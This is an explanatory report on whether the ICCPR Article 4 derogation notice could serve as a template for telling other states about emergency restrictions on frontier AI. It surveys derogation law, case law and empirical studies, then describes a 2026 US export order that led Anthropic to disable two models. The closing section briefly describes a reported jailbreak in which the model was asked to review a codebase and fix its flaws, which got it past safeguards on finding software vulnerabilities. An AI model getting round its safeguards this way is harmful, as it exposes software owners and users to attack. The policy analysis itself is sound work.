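# Notifying an international body of emergency restrictions on frontier AI: the human rights derogation notice as a template

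## What is a derogation notice, and how does the procedure work?

A government can order a company to switch off an AI system used worldwide, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. No treaty specifically requires that government to tell other states what it has stopped, or why. International human rights law imposes a similar duty for a different kind of emergency measure, and states fulfil it by sending a derogation notice.

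A derogation is a temporary, declared suspension of some treaty obligations, which the treaty itself allows in an emergency. In a derogation notice, the state formally tells an international body what it has suspended and why. Several human rights treaties have such a procedure, and the one with the most parties is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). This United Nations treaty of 1966, in force since 1976, protects rights such as free speech, fair trial and freedom of movement. A state that relies on Article 4 of the ICCPR to derogate must immediately inform the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, the official who receives communications about a treaty and passes them to the other parties.

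A frontier AI system is a model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances. Developers produce a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is a separate activity, and a government could halt either one without halting the other. Both use compute, or processing power, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or chips. An emergency restriction is an urgent government order that suspends, limits or withdraws a frontier AI system or halts its development. Verification means using evidence beyond a state's word to check that the state is carrying out the measure it declared.

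States have used the Article 4 procedure for half a century, but nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply it to restrictions on AI. The search for one was limited and could have missed it.

### Why the Covenant has a derogation clause

The Covenant lets states restrict many rights at any time, even when there is no emergency, and without giving notice. These ordinary restrictions are called limitations. Article 12, for example, lets a state restrict freedom of movement to protect public health. The governments that drafted the Covenant argued over why it needed derogations when it already allowed limitations.

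Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, traces the argument through the negotiations of 1947 to 1952. The United Kingdom proposed a derogation clause, while the United States and the Netherlands, among others, preferred general limitation clauses. The negotiators worried that if the treaty gave a state at war no lawful way to suspend particular obligations, it would suspend all of them and tell nobody. France then objected to confining the clause to wartime, since a state could be in extraordinary peril without being at war. Other governments replied that "public emergency" would be extremely hard to define and to police. Under the compromise of 1952, emergencies other than war could count, but only if they threatened the life of the nation, and the state had to inform every other party through a formal procedure.

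The drafters also required states to give reasons. Governments had often abused emergency powers, so "a mere notification would not be enough", according to Marc Bossuyt's 1987 guide to the drafting records, which Comstock quotes. The other parties need the reasons to judge whether the measure fits the danger, because they learn from a bare notice only that a state has suspended something.

### The procedure, from emergency to termination

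Article 4 is short, and two later documents explain it in more detail. The fullest official interpretation is *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the Covenant. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984) came out of a meeting of legal experts in Sicily. Neither document has the force of a treaty, though the Committee applies its own interpretation when it examines states' conduct.

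A state may derogate only when a danger threatens the life of the nation. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the territory, and it must threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulty alone does not qualify, and the threat must be actual or imminent, not merely feared. European law is looser on timing. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a summary of case law by the Court's registry, a state need not wait for disaster to strike before it acts, and a crisis in a single region can be enough. The choice between these two readings could determine whether a government may derogate to restrict a technology that has not yet done any harm.

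The state must then officially proclaim the emergency, following its own constitution and laws. General Comment 29 treats this step as essential to the rule of law when it is under most strain. The Siracusa Principles add that national law should set out the procedure for proclaiming an emergency before one arises.

A measure must also be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further in content, area and duration than the emergency strictly requires. This test applies first to the decision to suspend an obligation and again to each action the government takes under the suspension. Sir Nigel Rodley, a member of the UN Human Rights Committee, argued for the second application while the Committee was drafting the general comment. The Committee's *Summary record of the 1902nd meeting* (2001) reports his example, a European judgment against Turkey for failing to bring a detainee before a judge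 in time. Turkey lost even though it had filed a valid notice of derogation. Rodley's colleagues accepted his point, and it appears in paragraph 4 of the final text.

Proportionality also determines whether a state should derogate at all. If an ordinary limitation would deal with the danger, a derogation is not strictly required, and the state should not use one. The Committee says that in natural catastrophes, violent mass demonstrations and major industrial accidents, ordinary limits on freedom of movement (Article 12) and freedom of assembly (Article 21) are generally enough. On this view, many real emergencies should not lead to a notice.

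Measures that pass the test must also meet two conditions. They may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin, and they may not breach the state's other obligations under international law.

States cannot suspend some rights even in an emergency. Article 4 lists the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, the ban on imprisoning people because they cannot fulfil a contract, the ban on retroactive criminal punishment, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Committee has added others by interpretation, including the humane treatment of prisoners, the presumption of innocence and a detainee's right to have a court review the detention. Some of these rights can still be limited. For example, a state may restrict outward religious practice under the ordinary conditions in Article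 18.

A state does not need permission to take emergency measures, but it must send its notice immediately after taking them. The Secretary-General circulates the notice to the other parties without ruling on it, leaving judgement to those parties and the Committee. The parties may ask for more information through the Secretary-General. The Committee examines the measures when it reviews the state's periodic report and when individuals complain under the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty by which a state accepts such complaints. It decides those complaints on written information from the two sides and does not carry out inspections.

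The deference a state receives depends on the forum. Under the Siracusa Principles, a national government's judgement that a measure is strictly necessary is not conclusive. The European Court allows governments a wide "margin of appreciation" because it considers them closer to the emergency than an international judge can be, but it makes the final decision and has occasionally ruled against them. In 2021, it held that Armenia had not shown that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation.

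A state usually has to send more than one notice. The CCPR Centre's *Required procedure for legitimate derogation from the ICCPR*, a one-page checklist from the COVID-19 period, calls for a further notice when the state takes more derogating measures, extends the emergency or ends it. Under the Siracusa Principles, the state should send the final notice on the day the derogation ends. It must then restore all rights in full, review the lasting effects of the measures and compensate people who suffered injustice under them.

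### What the notice must contain

Article 4 requires a state to report which provisions it has derogated from and why. By 2001 the Committee had seen enough perfunctory letters to ask for full information about the measures, a clear explanation of the reasons, and full documentation of the relevant law. The Siracusa Principles divide the required information into five items, and two notices show how far states can differ in providing them. Guatemala sent one at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it appears in the depositary's circular, the United Nations' *Guatemala : notification en vertu du paragraphe 3 de l'article 4* (2020). Uruguay's military-era government sent the other, which appears in the UN Treaty Series as the United Nations' *Notification under article 4* (1979).

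| Item in the Siracusa Principles | Guatemala, 9 March 2020 | Uruguay, 28 June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions derogated from | Articles 12 and 21 | None named |
| The proclamation and the laws that govern the emergency | Decree 5/2020 attached | None mentioned |
| Effective date and period | Decree of 5 March, measures for 30 days | None; details promised for a later report |
| Reasons, with a brief account of the facts | The World Health Organization's declaration on the coronavirus epidemic | The emergency is "a matter of universal knowledge" |
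| Expected effect on Covenant rights | Restricts assembly, demonstration and movement; no detail | None given |

The Uruguayan foreign minister suggested that his letter might seem unnecessary, since everyone already knew about the situation. He asked the Secretary-General to treat the duty to notify as formally fulfilled.

Every other party receives whatever a state writes in its notice. Article 4 does not provide for a sealed annex, a confidential part that only named reviewers can read, so a government has to leave out anything it needs to keep secret. A government can also give notice without conceding that it has breached anything. In the European system, as the European Court's guide explains, states usually write that their measures "may" involve a derogation. The Court first asks whether the measures were lawful under the ordinary rules, and it considers the derogation only if they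 were not.

### Guatemala in March 2020

Guatemala was the first state to derogate over COVID-19, by Comstock's account. It already knew the procedure well. A month earlier, on 7 February, it had notified the Secretary-General of an emergency in three municipalities, three days after the president declared it, according to the United Nations' circular of that date, *Guatemala* (2020).

On 5 March President Alejandro Giammattei declared a nationwide emergency by decree, eight days before Guatemala confirmed its first case of the disease. On 9 March Guatemala's ambassador in New York wrote to the Secretary-General. The letter had two substantive paragraphs, and the United Nations circulated it the next day with a footnote saying that the decree was on file for consultation. The Guatemalan Congress did not ratify the decree until 12 March, so the other parties to the Covenant had the notice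 before the domestic procedure was complete.

The letter was good administrative work. It was sent quickly, identified the articles, stated a period and came with the legal text. Its justification was much weaker. The ambassador pointed only to the World Health Organization, and did not describe the danger to Guatemala or explain why ordinary limitations would fail. The second omission is more awkward because the Committee had singled out Articles 12 and 21 nineteen years earlier as flexible enough for most disasters. A pandemic may be different, but the ambassador did not try to show that.

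The notice may also have been incomplete. According to Garcia Bodan's *COVID-19*, a law firm's summary of the Guatemalan rules, the decree restricted the constitutional right to freedom of action and affected state employees' right to strike, as well as movement and assembly. The ambassador mentioned only movement and assembly. The omission may be defensible, since the Covenant has no article on strikes as such, but a foreign government would have had to read the decree to learn what the notice left out.

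The follow-up letters show how the duty to report changes works in practice. On 21 March the president amended the decree to impose a curfew from 4 p.m. to 4 a.m. between 22 and 29 March. Guatemala reported the change on 23 March in a letter that quoted the curfew's terms in full. The Secretary-General's circular, another United Nations document titled *Guatemala* (2020), is dated 31 March, so other states received formal notice of the curfew two days after its first term had ended. The president decreed a first extension of thirty days on 24 March. The notice took effect on 26 March, and the United Nations circulated it on 6 April, three days after the original period expired.

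Article 4 requires the derogating state to give notice immediately but sets no deadline for the depositary to circulate it, so a prompt notice can still reach its recipients late. Translation from Spanish may explain some of the delay.

Guatemala's president decreed the next extension on 20 April, and the government's notice of it reached the United Nations on 30 April. Further notices followed on 2 June and 3 August, by which time the list of decrees that each letter had to cite was growing long. Because the renewals came in thirty-day steps, the government had to restate its case repeatedly, at least on paper.

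### When a state sends no notice, or an empty one

States have often neglected the duty to notify, and the Committee complains in General Comment 29 that it has sometimes learned of an emergency only incidentally, while reading a periodic report. The Committee considers that it can review the measures even without a notice, because its duty to monitor compliance with Article 4 does not depend on one.

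It is harder to say whether a state loses the right to derogate if the emergency was real and the measures were proportionate, but the government never sent the notice. The UN Human Rights Committee came closest to an answer in *Jorge Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay* (1981).

The complainants were five Uruguayans living in Mexico who had stood in the elections of 1966 and 1971 for left-wing groups that the government later declared illegal. In September 1976 a decree, Institutional Act No. 4, took away their political rights, including the vote, for fifteen years. They complained in 1978. The empty notice in the table above arrived in New York in July 1979, almost three years after the decree. A year later Uruguay relied on the notice in its defence, arguing that it had been free to suspend Article 25, on political participation, because that article is not among those that Article 4 protects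 from suspension.

The Committee rejected Uruguay's defence and found a violation of Article 25. It said that the "substantive right" to derogate "may not depend on a formal notification", so the defective notice did not settle the case against Uruguay. But a state that invokes an emergency in proceedings before the Committee must give a sufficiently detailed account of the facts, and Uruguay had given none, either in the notice or afterwards. The fuller report it had promised in 1979 had not arrived by April 1981. Without that information, the Committee could not find that valid reasons for derogating existed. Even assuming there had been an emergency, it saw no ground for stripping every candidate of certain parties of all political rights for fifteen years, whether or not the person had ever advocated violence.

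So under the Covenant, a government that forgot to send a notice might still defend its measures later with good evidence, while one that sent it on time but explained nothing would probably lose. The Committee hedged with "may not", however, and other authorities are stricter. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state that fails to notify in due form breaches its obligations to the other parties and may lose defences it would otherwise have had. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the present Court took over its work, went further. It decided in a 1983 report on Cyprus and Turkey that the European clause does not apply at all without an official and public notice of derogation.

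The stricter rule gives governments a stronger reason to file. But under it, a court may have to rule against a sensible measure because an official failed to send a notice. The Committee understandably kept some discretion, since it deals with states whose administrative capacity varies widely.

### The European and American versions

The European Convention on Human Rights has a derogation clause in Article 15, which its drafters took from an early draft of Article 4 of the Covenant. The American Convention on Human Rights has one in Article 27, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has none. A state derogating from the European Convention notifies the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and a state derogating from the American Convention notifies the Secretary General of the Organization of American States. Each Secretary General then informs the other parties. A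 state that belongs to both the Covenant and a regional convention may therefore have to send two notices about the same emergency measure.

The American clause, like Article 4, requires the state to inform the other parties immediately, and it also requires the notice to give the date set for the suspension to end. The European clause requires the state to keep the Secretary General "fully informed" of its measures and reasons, but it sets no deadline for doing so and does not expressly require a list of the articles affected. The European Court has accepted Turkish notices that named no articles, in cases where neither side objected.

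The European text sets no deadline for notification, so the Strasbourg institutions had to decide how long a state could wait. They first ruled on this in 1958, in a case that Greece brought against the United Kingdom over emergency measures in Cyprus. The Commission held that a state may notify after it has acted but must do so without avoidable delay. It found three months too long and was not persuaded that the emergency had delayed the notice.

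Three years later the Court decided the case of Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had detained without trial. The detention powers came into force on 8 July 1957, and Ireland wrote to the Secretary General on 20 July. The Court found that these twelve days did not amount to a delay. It also accepted the contents of the notice, which were copies of the act and the proclamation and a one-sentence statement of purpose. Ireland did not have to publish the notice at home.

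The third ruling followed the colonels' coup in Greece on 21 April 1967, and it is the most useful because the Greek government sent its information in instalments. The letters appear in the European Commission's admissibility decision, *Government of Denmark v. The Government of Greece* (1968). On 3 May, twelve days after the coup, the Greek representative reported that a royal decree had suspended ten articles of the Greek constitution because of unspecified "internal dangers". On 25 May he sent the text of the decree and of the suspended articles. He did not describe the supposed emergency until 19 September, when he gave a long account of strikes, riots and communist plots, limited to what state security allowed him to disclose. Denmark, Norway and Sweden filed their complaints the next day.

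A Sub-Commission of the European Commission of Human Rights assessed each instalment of Greece's notice in *The Greek Case*, a report of October 1969. It found that Greece had sent its letter of 3 May in time but had given its reasons too late, more than four months after that letter. Greece had also failed to send some of its later laws, including its new constitution, and had never reported how many people it was holding without a court order. The Sub-Commission concluded that Greece had not fully met its duty to inform.

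Greece had supplied a good deal of information during the litigation, but the Sub-Commission also held, with one member dissenting, that this could not replace a proper notice, because a case file reaches only the tribunal and the parties, whereas a notice reaches every state in the system. This is in tension with the Uruguayan decision, in which the Human Rights Committee was ready to hear the justification for the first time during the proceedings. The Committee wanted enough information to decide a complaint, while the Sub-Commission was also concerned with governments outside the case, which could learn what Greece had done only if Greece told them.

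Under these rulings, a delay of twelve days is acceptable and one of three months is too long. A state that gives notice in the sixth week has little guidance beyond the general duty to avoid delay.

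## Do governments file the notices, and do the notices restrain them?

Most governments that restrict rights in an emergency never send a notice to the United Nations. Those that do are more likely to put time limits on their measures, but no study has shown that sending the notice causes them to do so. Much of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when nearly every government faced the same danger at the same time, so researchers could compare their responses.

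### How often states file

During the pandemic the ICCPR had 173 parties, any of which could derogate. Comstock puts the number that did so over COVID-19 by February 2021 at about 20 in one passage and 23 in another, or roughly one party in eight. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) names 23 such states through June 2021. It also cites a count by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law of more than 100 countries that had declared emergencies at home.

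A few states sent most of the notices. Of the 92 in Chaudhry and colleagues' list, Guatemala sent 18 and Peru 17, while eight states sent one each. It is clearer which states sent notices than how many were sent in total. Comstock counts 102 in a shorter period, and Chaudhry and colleagues give a total of 115 elsewhere in their study.

Governments were more willing to notify their regional organisations than the United Nations. *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (Helfer, 2021) reports that by early May 2020, 12 of the 24 parties to the American Convention, 10 of the 47 parties to the European Convention and 14 of the 173 parties to the ICCPR had derogated. All but two of those 14 had also notified a regional body. So ten of the 22 states that notified a regional body had not notified the United Nations, although they had already done nearly all the paperwork.

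The filing rate was low before the pandemic too. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) compares the notices sent under the ICCPR and the two regional conventions with a list of emergencies drawn mainly from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. It counts 1,193 country-years (one country in one year) between 1977 and 2007 in which a party to at least one of the treaties faced an emergency and could have derogated. Governments had a derogation in force in about a fifth of them.

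These percentages do not measure compliance, because a state that relies on ordinary limitations has nothing to notify. In its *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic*, adopted on 24 April 2020, the Human Rights Committee complained that several parties had taken emergency measures "seriously affecting" their obligations without sending a notice. It did not name them. It called on states that were derogating to notify immediately, but it also repeated its advice not to derogate where ordinary limitations would be enough. A government that had filed nothing could therefore claim to be following that advice, and other states could not tell from its silence whether that was true.

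Domestic law can also make it hard for a government to derogate. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry, 2025) describes the case of India, whose constitution allows a national emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion. India imposed its lockdown of March 2020 at four hours' notice and did not derogate from any treaty. Since Article 4 requires an official proclamation of emergency, the Indian government might have struggled to derogate properly even if it had wanted to. A government could face the same difficulty in an AI emergency if its constitution recognises only wars and rebellions as emergencies.

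Even where the constitution poses no obstacle, domestic law rarely prompts officials to send a notice. Helfer found only one constitution, Armenia's, that refers to derogations from international commitments. He cites a 2018 statute in the Dominican Republic as a rare example of an emergency law that requires a notice.

### Which governments file, and when

Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that stable democracies had roughly twice the odds of derogating in an emergency year, as did countries with a court that could rule on executive action. The two features predicted derogation best in combination. A stable democracy without such a court had about a seventh of the odds of one with it, and was not statistically distinguishable from an unstable or undemocratic state without one. However, the measure of courts is crude because it records only whether a court has this power, not whether its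 judges dare to use it.

The paper attributes the pattern to domestic politics. Suppose a government notifies the United Nations that it is restricting assembly in one violent region for twelve months. Voters and judges at home are then more likely to believe that the threat is real and to tolerate the restriction for a while. The notice also lets them check whether the government restricts only assembly, only in that region, and only for those twelve months. A government that does not fear its voters or courts gains little from filing a notice, and may draw attention to repression that would otherwise stay hidden.

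Hafner-Burton and colleagues also tested explanations based on foreign pressure and found no support for them. Countries that received more aid from the United States and the European Union, or traded more with them, were no more or less likely to derogate. The number of human rights treaties a country had ratified made no difference either. If this is right, other governments are a secondary audience for derogation notices, even though the notices are formally addressed to them.

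Routine also explains much of the filing. Peru sent 264 of the 586 notices in the 2011 dataset, largely because its constitution limits a state of emergency to sixty days and it sent another notice with each extension. Comstock estimates that states that had derogated before were about twice as likely to do so during the pandemic. She also cites the legal scholar Yoomin Won, who found that a high percentage of the derogating states referred to emergency provisions in their own constitutions. Won suggests that these governments may have treated the international notice as an extension of a domestic procedure.

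Derogations during the pandemic did not fit the older finding about democracies well. Estonia and Latvia derogated, but so did Ethiopia, Thailand and Togo, and none of the Nordic states did, though they are usually active in human rights law. Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry estimate that the odds of derogating were nearly four times as high in states at high risk of democratic backsliding, the deliberate weakening of civil liberties and of checks on a government. They put the probability that the association is positive at 93 per cent, which is suggestive but less certain than researchers usually require.

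Comstock's own study is mainly about timing. She modelled the chance that a notice would enter the UN system on a given day, using more than 70,000 observations, one for each country on each day from 3 January 2020 to 18 February 2021. Her main explanatory variable was a count of the World Health Organization's 277 public responses to the pandemic, such as guidance, reports and declarations. When the WHO issued a response, the chance of a derogation rose by about 30 per cent. Each additional thousand deaths worldwide raised it by about 12 per cent. A country's own cases, deaths and protests had no statistically significant effect.

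Comstock concludes that governments relied on the WHO to judge the danger and derogated to keep a global crisis from reaching them. The record of earlier outbreaks is at least consistent with this. In 2009, when the WHO advised against travel restrictions, Guatemala was the only state to cite the H1N1 influenza virus in a notice. States sent 44 notices under the ICCPR in 2014 and 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, and none mentioned Ebola.

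The statistical result is weaker than the number of observations suggests. The WHO count on any given day is the same for every country, so it can help explain when states derogated but not which ones did. Any other global trend in the same weeks, such as the rush into lockdown, could produce a similar pattern. Comstock got the same result when she lagged the WHO variable, which helps rule out reverse causation but not a common cause. She also appears to count renewals as new events, and the date of a renewal depends largely on the domestic calendar. Hafner-Burton and colleagues avoided that problem by recording only whether a state derogated in a given year.

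Comstock also compared derogations with public confidence in the WHO, using a survey of 40 countries, and found no clear relationship. Guatemala had one of the lowest levels of confidence and sent the most notices. If the WHO did influence governments, public trust in it does not seem to have been the reason. The WHO's possible influence offers some reason to think that a warning about AI from an international technical body could prompt governments to file notices before any harm occurred at home, provided they were willing to listen to that body.

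### What the notices tell other states

Comstock describes states that send notices of several pages, setting out the type of emergency, the districts affected and the duration. Other states send a sentence or two reporting only that they have derogated.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues measured part of this variation. For each country and year with a derogation, they calculated the share of notices that gave any information about the suspended rights and the share that gave any information about duration. The shares averaged 89 per cent for rights and 86 per cent for duration. Stable democracies scored about ten percentage points higher on rights and seven points higher on duration. Countries whose courts could rule on executive action scored 30 points higher on duration but no higher on rights.

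These figures are only slightly reassuring, because a government could name an article, give a date and offer no serious reason for the suspension, and its notice would still count as informative on both measures. The pandemic notices were similarly uneven. Almost all the derogating states specified time limits, which averaged 41 days, and 15 states later renewed or extended their derogations. But 15 of the 115 notices that Chaudhry and colleagues counted did not refer to any specific article.

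Turkey's series of notices under the European Convention in the early 1990s allowed other governments to follow the reported emergency as it shrank. In August 1990 Turkey suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces after a wave of killings. Early in 1991 it reported that it had lifted the restrictions in some of those provinces, and in May 1992 it withdrew the derogation for all but one of the rights. Israel, by contrast, has relied since 1991 on a derogation that refers to continuous threats to the country's existence, so readers cannot tell when to expect it to end.

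Vague notices may be worse than useless, according to the International Law Association (2025), a body of international lawyers whose committee on human rights in emergencies reviewed three decades of state practice. The committee considers that vagueness about timing or content reduces the protection of individuals. A new kind of emergency may be hard to describe, but the committee rejects that excuse for coups and terrorism, which states have faced many times. A government facing its first AI emergency could use the excuse with better reason, at least in its first notice.

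### What governments do after they file

The effect of a notice is hard to isolate because governments choose whether to derogate. A state with careful lawyers, active courts and a constitution that limits emergencies would probably behave better than average whether or not it notified the UN. Comparing it with a state that lacks all three would mostly show the effect of those differences. To find the effect of the notice, researchers would need to compare similar governments in similar emergencies where only some had filed, or find governments that filed for reasons unrelated to how they would otherwise have behaved.

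Neumayer (2013), in *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, used worldwide data from 1981 to 2008 to test whether governments violated rights more during derogation periods. Autocracies increased violations both of rights that the ICCPR lets states suspend and of rights that it does not. Anocracies, which fall between autocracy and democracy, increased some violations of both kinds. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that, in the countries where people most need protection, the treaty fails to shield the rights that states may not suspend.

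This is strong evidence that a notice does not stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence on whether notices help at all, because governments derogate during wars, coups and uprisings, when repression tends to rise anyway. Some autocracies might have behaved worse without a notice. The result for democracies is equally hard to attribute to the notices, since voters and courts may have restrained those governments.

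Chaudhry and colleagues compared governments facing the same emergency, following 139 countries for 69 weeks from March 2020 to June 2021. They estimated how likely a typical country was to adopt various measures with and without a derogation in force.

| Measure | With a derogation | Without a derogation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels public events | Nearly 100% | Above 95%, falling to just over 90% |
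| Restricts gatherings | Nearly 100% | 89–91% |
| Closes public transport | 73%, falling to 58% | 23–25 points lower |
| Restricts movement within the country | Nearly 100%, falling to 54% | 66%, falling to 18% |
| Limits international travel | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Has no problem with time limits on emergency measures | 86–89% | 66% |

The first five rows mostly confirm that derogating governments restricted more, as they had announced. The last row is more relevant to whether the notices restrain governments. States without a derogation had roughly a one-in-three chance of moderate problems with time limits, including measures with no end date, compared with 11 to 13 per cent for states with one.

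Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry find a similar gap and attribute it directly to derogation, arguing that the procedure requires states to specify time limits. This claim is too strong, because Article 4 does not require states to set an end date in advance. Many of the derogating states were also acting under constitutions with emergency provisions, and a domestic rule that an emergency expires after thirty or sixty days would produce both the time limit and the renewal notices.

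Chaudhry and colleagues found little difference between derogating states and other states on other kinds of abuse. Derogating states were four or five percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory measures altogether, but the gap had disappeared by June 2021. They write in their abstract that derogating states respected the rights that no emergency can suspend and that other states were more likely to violate them, but their detailed results show no measurable difference. They also found signs of more abusive enforcement in derogating states, perhaps because the police who enforce curfews don't know what diplomats have promised. Another possibility is that derogating invites scrutiny, so observers record abuses they would have missed elsewhere.

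The paper presents its findings as descriptive, not causal. Its human rights data had only five quarterly observations per country and changed too slowly to model each country separately, so it groups countries by region.

The companion study of backsliding found larger differences. Among states at high risk of backsliding, the chance of avoiding discriminatory measures was 45 to 53 per cent without a derogation and nearly 100 per cent with one. The chance of having no abusive enforcement was 16 to 21 per cent without a derogation and 25 to 45 per cent with one. But major restrictions on the media were more likely in high-risk states with a derogation, rising from 87 to 92 per cent without one to almost certain.

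The study's favourable results are less convincing for two reasons. First, all the high-risk states that derogated were in Central or South America, so the comparison may partly reflect regional institutions. Second, the backsliding index is built from the severity of rights violations during the pandemic, and the outcome measures come from the same research project. It is therefore unsurprising that backsliding states committed more violations, and differences among those states are hard to interpret.

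The clearest cases of restraint involve courts. After the September 2001 attacks, the United Kingdom derogated to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners, and the European Court of Human Rights later reached the same conclusion. The notice committed the government to a justification that judges could examine, though it did not prevent the detentions.

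Turkey's experience after the attempted coup of July 2016 is less encouraging. According to the International Law Association, Turkey declared an emergency and derogated from both the ICCPR and the European Convention. Over the next two years the government issued 32 emergency decrees, dismissed 125,678 people from public service, closed more than 4,000 organisations and made about 1,000 permanent changes to national law. Those permanent changes are hard to reconcile with a temporary suspension. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found that the declaration of emergency appeared to meet European standards, but that the measures went beyond what the Turkish constitution and international law allowed.

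### Emergencies that nobody declares

A duty to notify also depends on the government admitting there is an emergency. The International Law Association's committee calls an undeclared emergency a de facto emergency and describes three ways it can arise.

Emergency measures may continue after their legal authority has lapsed. In November 2014 Nigeria's House of Representatives refused to extend the state of emergency in the north-east, where the army was fighting the armed group Boko Haram, and the Senate did not resolve the matter. A US government report later found that the lapse had made little or no difference to daily operations there.

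A government may also write emergency powers into ordinary law, or use old laws that already contain them. The committee's examples include counter-terrorism legislation and the Hong Kong government's response to the 2019 protests. Or a government may take extraordinary measures in an obvious emergency but refuse to proclaim one. Russia did this in the second Chechen war, which began in 1999. It called the fighting an anti-terrorist operation and never notified a derogation, probably because it did not want to acknowledge an armed conflict to which humanitarian law would apply.

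The second route is the most relevant to AI. A government can stop an AI system under its existing trade, security or product-safety laws without declaring an emergency. A duty to notify that depended on such a declaration would then not apply.

Other UN procedures do not reliably record the emergencies that governments fail to notify. The committee read the documents for 193 states from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records, up to the summer of 2019. Most of the reports did not mention an emergency, though outside sources showed that there had been several. Some documents gave an emergency several paragraphs and others a sentence, and they used words such as "crisis" inconsistently.

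The legal penalty for failing to notify is also uncertain. The International Law Association considers that a state that does not notify cannot rely on the right to derogate and remains bound by the treaty in full. That is stricter than the Human Rights Committee's decision on Uruguay. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has treated failure to notify as a separate violation, as in a 2007 judgment against Ecuador. But the Association concedes that human rights bodies often still take an emergency into account when assessing whether a measure was proportionate. A government that does not notify can therefore hope for some of the benefit of derogating without the exposure that a notice brings.

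### Proposals for reform

Helfer begins by noting that many states adopt emergency measures but few of them derogate. He proposes changes in five areas, which he calls embeddedness, engagement, information, timing and scope.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues, including Helfer, had already raised the possibility of redesigning derogation clauses. They thought that in democracies with strong courts and little political violence, the existing system did less harm than many lawyers feared. Its weakness was that governments with no intention of keeping their promises could derogate without consequences at home or abroad.

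The International Law Association's committee argues that notification works only if the monitoring bodies review derogations robustly and do not treat them as paperwork. Depositaries have occasionally done more than pass letters on. In March 2020 the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, wrote to the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, about his government's COVID-19 emergency, although Hungary was not among the states that derogated.

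### The United States and China

The two countries where most frontier AI development takes place have little or no visible record of using the procedure. The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 and so has the duty to notify. It is not among the 33 states that Hafner-Burton and colleagues recorded as derogating from any of the three treaties through 2008, or among the 23 that derogated from the ICCPR over COVID-19.

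The first of those lists covers the years after the September 2001 attacks. While the United Kingdom derogated over its detention powers, President George W. Bush set up military commissions to try foreign suspects under rules that, in the International Law Association's judgement, severely undermined the guarantees of a fair trial. Yet the United States does not appear on the list. Neither list covers the years from 2009 to 2019 or the period since June 2021, so only a search of the depositary's register could establish that the United States has never filed a notice.

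China is also absent from both lists, for a simpler reason. It signed the Covenant in 1998 but, by all general accounts, has never ratified it, and only parties owe notices under Article 4.

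## What emergency restrictions on frontier AI have governments imposed or proposed?

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to stop two frontier AI systems. It did so without declaring an emergency or using any law written for AI. Members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed emergency powers specifically for AI, and the European Union has a slower power in its AI Act. Neither of the two American bills with published text would require the government to tell other countries when it used its power.

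### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's newest models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, run on the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that limited its help with tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to fewer customers.

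At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

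The government did not demand a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, late that evening. Its older models stayed online.

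An export order can apply to people inside the United States because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The firm also warned clients that their sales platforms or coding tools might be sending requests to the two models automatically. An order addressed to a supplier's supplier could therefore stop part of a business's software from working.

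### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic wrote that the letter cited national security without giving details. Officials told the company orally that they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. Anthropic later explained that the information came from a report by Amazon researchers.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company had never promised perfect safeguards, and it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of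 millions of people.

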